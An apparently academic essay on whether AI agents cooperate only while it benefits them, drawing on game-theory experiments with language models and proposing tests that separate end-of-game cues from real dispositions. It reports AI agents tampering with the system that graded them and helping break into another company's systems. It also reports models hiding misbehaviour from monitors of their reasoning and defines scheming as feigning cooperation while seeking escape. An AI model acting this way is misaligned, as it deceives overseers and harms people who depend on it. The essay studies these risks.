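Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, comes closest to making the whole argument. He was responding to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning who expect future agents to learn mainly from their own experience. Byrnes predicts that such an agent would "act cooperative when acting cooperative is in its selfish best interest" and turn on people as soon as cooperation stopped benefiting it. He thinks an agent that watches people follow a norm learns what happens to those who follow it, but does not come to want to follow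 it. If following norms benefits the agent in 95 percent of situations, he sees no reason to expect it to follow them in the other 5 percent.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, make a related argument that doesn't require any AI system to plan ahead. They start from Samuel Butler's 1863 suggestion that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours, and ask what happens if that dependence weakens. In their model, AI systems that make more copies of themselves become more common. An aligned system uses some of its resources to help people, while a self-directed one uses everything to copy itself. Systems in the same lineage share weights and hardware, so one fault can stop them all at once, and people then decide which to restore.

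A simplified example with invented numbers shows how helping people can benefit a lineage of AI systems. In a normal year, each self-directed system becomes three and each aligned system becomes two. In one year out of five, a fault stops every system, and people restore only the aligned ones. A lineage with no aligned systems dies out at the first fault. If a share f of the lineage is aligned, its size is multiplied by 3 − f in a normal year and by f in a year with a fault. Long-run growth is fastest when f is 60 percent. If half of the self-directed systems could restart themselves after a fault, the share that maximizes growth would fall to zero.

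In this model, helpful behaviour becomes rarer when systems no longer need human help to recover, even though no system decides to defect. Lo and Zhao find that it can also disappear if people stop making the effort to direct their help towards aligned systems, or if they first enforce alignment by restricting which systems may run and later lift the restrictions. These results come from a mathematical model, so they show that dependence can sustain cooperation and that losing dependence can end it, but not how likely either outcome is.

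### What training rewards

Some researchers deliberately build agents whose cooperation depends on the partner. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) develops reinforcement learners that roughly match how cooperative their opponent has been. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023), Du, Leibo and colleagues write that an agent meeting unfamiliar partners needs to reciprocate with like-minded ones and resist exploitation by others.

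Byrnes exempts today's language models from his argument because they acquire most of their behaviour by learning to imitate human text. If one seems nice, he takes that as some evidence that it is, because it has inherited its tendencies from people. He adds that callous behaviour is appearing in small but increasing amounts as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. When readers questioned him, he explained that he had in mind systems whose behaviour comes entirely, or almost entirely, from reinforcement learning.

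Even with reinforcement learning, cooperation doesn't have to depend on the future. Tennant and colleagues' moral reward penalizes a model as soon as it betrays a cooperative partner, whether or not the partner can retaliate. So whether the first step of the argument holds depends on the reward developers use.

### Cooperation valued for its own sake

People evolved in groups where they met the same individuals repeatedly, and most came to care about others. Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, explains friendship, gratitude, sympathy and some aspects of guilt as adaptations that regulate the exchange of favours. Training an AI system to reciprocate might similarly lead it to value its partners' welfare, which would give it a reason to cooperate even in the last round.

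Nate Soares sets out this objection in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) and rejects it. Kindness probably spread among our ancestors because it helped them form alliances and win trust, but an agent could get the same benefits by building a record of honesty or making its thinking easy to inspect. Soares also doubts that kindness would last in an AI system that examined its own goals. The system might be kind when thinking about particular people and ruthless when thinking about game theory in general, then notice the conflict and discard the kindness.

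One commenter on Soares's post replied that an agent that already valued altruism, and endorsed valuing it, would try to avoid changes to itself that would remove that value. The commenter agreed that a value the agent had only partly absorbed might not survive. The exchange contains no experiments, and another commenter argued that experiments could now settle the question.

Human kindness does not guarantee cooperation in a last round either. Experienced players in Embrey and colleagues' experiment almost never cooperated in the last round, and Affonso cites other studies in which 10 to 20 percent of people did. These players were mostly anonymous strangers playing for small sums, so their choices may be weak evidence of how people treat friends or colleagues.

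An agent's cooperation can also depend on its partner rather than on the prospect of future interactions. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that values other players' payoffs only to the extent that it believes they do the same. The paper tests the agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and in a setting where every interaction is unique.

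Suppose Ann values each of Bob's points at a fraction w of one of her own because he has cooperated for nine rounds. If he cooperates again in round 10, the last round, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w to her and defecting is worth 5. She cooperates if w is at least two thirds, even though she knows that Bob can never repay her. If he had betrayed her earlier, she might have stopped caring about his points and defected. So a model's retaliation against defectors doesn't show that it will defect when the game is about to end.

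Another reader of Byrnes's post questioned whether reinforcement learning produces calculating agents, suggesting that it might instead give an agent a collection of attractions and aversions that do not add up to a coherent plan. Byrnes answered that an agent can be callous without explicitly thinking about reward, and that an agent that keeps learning will quickly gain experience of anything new. That answer fits Friedrich and colleagues' DQN sellers, which reached the same closing date tens of thousands of times. It is less convincing for an ending that happens only once, because the agent has no earlier example to learn from. Byrnes acknowledged an exception of this kind for irreversible actions.

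### When the dealings are over

Real systems seldom have an announced last round. A company's purchasing agent may finish its business with one supplier while still dealing with many others, who could hear how it behaved. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes more broadly that much cooperation depends on norms, precedents and institutions with a long history.

Ann gains 2 points by defecting in her last round with Bob. If other players then refuse to cooperate with her, she loses 2 points for every round of mutual cooperation she would have had with them. With ten such rounds ahead, defecting against Bob raises her expected score only if the chance that the others find out is below 10 percent.

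Reputation offers no such protection if everyone knows when all their dealings will end. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) proves that backward induction still leads to defection at every step of a repeated game in which players can give up some of their own payoff to help one another and everyone sees the full history. The proof requires a fixed final step that all the players know, and few real markets or workplaces have one.

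A system could also lose its reason to protect its reputation long before its dealings end. Suppose Ann becomes able to earn 2.9 points per round without a partner. If she is shut out of cooperation, she now loses 0.1 points per round instead of 2. Over ten rounds, she loses 1 point, which is less than the 2 she gains by defecting, so she should defect even if everyone is certain to find out. Independence of this kind also removes the incentive to help people in Lo and Zhao's model. For larger systems, this independence may matter more than any countdown, but the ten-round experiments cannot measure it.

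There is good evidence that some language models notice an explicit ending. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), groups of agents decided how many tokens to contribute to a shared fund. In the tenth round, a Qwen model wrote that there would be no more opportunities for cooperation or punishment, so it would keep its tokens. The study describes this last-round collapse in cooperation as common under all its conditions. Models can also misjudge an ending, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently did when it rushed to finish its work despite having plenty of context left.

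### Correct play in a points game

The Qwen model's stated aim was to maximise its score. Keeping the tokens is the correct move for a player with that aim, and is no more a sign of bad intent than a bluff in poker. A model that defects against another program in a game for points might still deal honestly with a person who relies on it.

However, developers also use scores to train and test AI systems on practical tasks, and the systems sometimes break the rules. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. This weakens the claim that pursuing a score is harmless outside a game. But it is not an example of an endgame effect, because nothing in Lo and Zhao's account suggests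 that the agents were reacting to the end of their dealings with anyone.

In *Self-dialogue*, Byrnes defines scheming as pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for an opportunity to escape control or do something very harmful. A system that looks for such an opportunity but never finds one still counts as scheming, so even years of good behaviour would not show that a system was safe. To detect scheming, an experimenter would have to create situations in which the system believed it could defect without consequences.

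### Dispositions and cues

A learned disposition, such as defecting whenever the partner can no longer respond, appears wherever the incentives are the same. A response to a cue depends on a feature of the prompt, such as the phrase "round 10 of 10". An ordinary last round contains both the incentive and the cue, so a test has to separate them.

| | Prompt announces a final round | Prompt does not mention a final round |
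|---|---|---|
| **Partner can still respond** | Only a model reacting to the cue defects | Neither kind of model defects |
| **Partner can no longer respond** | Both kinds of model defect | Only a model with the disposition defects |

An experimenter could create the situation in the top left by announcing that round 10 is the last but that Bob can fine Ann afterwards. For the bottom right, Bob could mention that he is about to leave, with neither player seeing a round number.

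A model could have picked up such a cue from textbooks. According to *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026), the solutions to well-known games such as the prisoner's dilemma appear thousands of times in training text. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model worked it out. Giving the model solved examples reduced its success on two-by-two games from 34 to 10 percent, possibly because it copied the pattern of the examples instead of calculating.

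The names of the options can also cue a model to cooperate. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the wording of a prisoner's dilemma but not its structure. When the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", the larger models cooperated almost every time, whatever the framing or payoff values, even when they were told the equilibrium. When the options were called "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two. Affonso, like Pal and colleagues, labelled the options with letters, so this effect cannot explain the last-round cooperation they observed, but it could explain such cooperation in a study that used "Cooperate" and "Defect".

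A model may still recognise a game when the wording is changed. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) presented tic-tac-toe, among other disguises, as a game of claiming numbers that add up to 15. The two games are equivalent because the numbers 1 to 9 can be arranged in a three-by-three grid so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. The models' performance hardly changed across most of the disguises, and summaries of their reasoning often mentioned the original game. Some models may have recognised the game without naming it.

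The same problem could arise in repeated games. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words as it reasons. Words such as "strategy" and "behavior" kept appearing, which suggests that the model recognised the setting as an economic game. In one game against a tit-for-tat opponent, the model at first considered that the opponent might be playing tit-for-tat, but it defected in round 17 because it had become preoccupied with the idea that the opponent was trying to punish and exploit it. A model that defects late may therefore have misread its partner rather than responded to the end of the game.

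Payne and Alloui-Cros give three reasons to think that the models in their tournaments were reasoning and not just repeating memorized material. Many of the situations were new, models from different companies played in different styles, and the models' explanations adapted to their opponents. These points are stronger evidence about play in the middle of a match than in a known last round. A particular sequence of moves may be absent from a model's training data, but that data probably states many times that rational players defect at the end. Different styles could also come from differences in training.

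A model can combine recall and reasoning, for example by remembering that nobody can retaliate after the last round and correctly applying this to an unfamiliar game. Whether the model remembered the idea or worked it out makes little difference to a player it has just defected against, but it matters for predicting what the model will do elsewhere, because a memorised answer should appear only when the model recognises the type of game.

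### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Several studies have compared games with known and open endings. Pal and colleagues did so by changing one phrase in the prompt. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares prisoner's dilemmas of a fixed length with games that continue with a stated probability. These comparisons show whether announcing the ending affects a model's behavior, but the model could be responding to either the incentive or the wording.

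An experimenter could learn more by changing when the game ends. The prompt might announce ten rounds and then, in round 7, extend the game to twenty. A model that responds to the incentive should wait until round 20 to defect, while one that associates round 10 with defection may still defect then. The experimenter could also call round 10 the last and then continue the game. A model that defects in round 10 and cooperates again in round 11 was probably responding to the announcement, although its partner's reaction to the defection could complicate the result. Pal and colleagues and Affonso did not test either change, because their games with a known end stopped when the prompt said they would.

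To test endings that a model must infer, the experimenter could leave the rounds unnumbered and have Bob mention that he is closing his business after the next order. In control conversations, Bob would make a similar remark that does not imply an end to the relationship, such as that he is moving to a new office. More late defection in the first group would be evidence that the model can recognise an ending without round numbers.

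A test with unfamiliar games could vary the payoffs from one game to the next. In half the games, cooperating in the last round should earn more whatever the partner does, so a model that repeats the standard advice to defect at the end would choose wrongly. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* includes a partial version of this test, with 48 randomly generated games in neutral wording. A model with 8 billion parameters settled on cooperation in only two of them when it always gave its most likely answer. This supports the idea that its usual cooperation depended on familiar wording, but it does not show how the model would respond as the end of a game approached.

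An experimenter could test whether reward training makes cooperation depend on the future by comparing two copies of the same model. One copy would train on repeated games with random endings, and the other would not. Both would then play a task new to them, in which the experimenter announces the last round. The trained copy should defect more often in that round if it has learned to cooperate for the sake of later rewards, but it may keep cooperating if it has learned a habit or come to value its partner's success. Piche and colleagues compared models during reward training but did not report the models' choices in each round.

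### What greater capability might change

A more capable system might defect late in a game because it is better at recognising when defection can no longer reduce its future rewards. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested models with up to 32 billion parameters in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. The largest instruction-trained model contributed more when the game had a stated chance of continuing than when its length was fixed. But even when the prompt identified the final round, the model contributed its usual amount in that round at every temperature setting except one. The study contrasts this with the last-round defection that Affonso found in larger models, and suggests that backward induction may require a model above a certain size.

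That explanation is plausible for defection that spreads to earlier rounds, but defecting only in the last round requires no backward induction. The 32-billion-parameter model may therefore have failed to account for the end of the game, or it may not have been trying to maximise its tokens.

Among larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro defected in known last rounds, while several of Anthropic's largest models often kept cooperating. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in their training.

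Greater foresight could instead reduce late defection. A system that looks beyond its current partner may still see something to lose in the last round, because other partners could hear about a betrayal, or its developer could discover it and retrain the system. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated more than its predecessor when matches were likely to continue, but almost never cooperated when they were likely to end immediately. Better foresight may therefore make a system more cooperative in long relationships and less cooperative in short ones.

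Stronger training could also teach a system to cooperate when it has nothing to gain. Piche and colleagues' Advantage Alignment, for example, removed almost all the training reward for last-round defection. Byrnes expects that developers can correct flagrant lying and cheating in current models with ordinary feedback, but he thinks this will eventually fail because a sufficiently capable system could foresee the correction and hide the behaviour that would trigger it.

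Some evidence suggests that training can encourage concealment even without such long-range planning. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up. A developer who trains a system to cooperate in announced last rounds would therefore also need to test it on endings unlike those in training, including some where the system has reason to believe nobody will check what it did.
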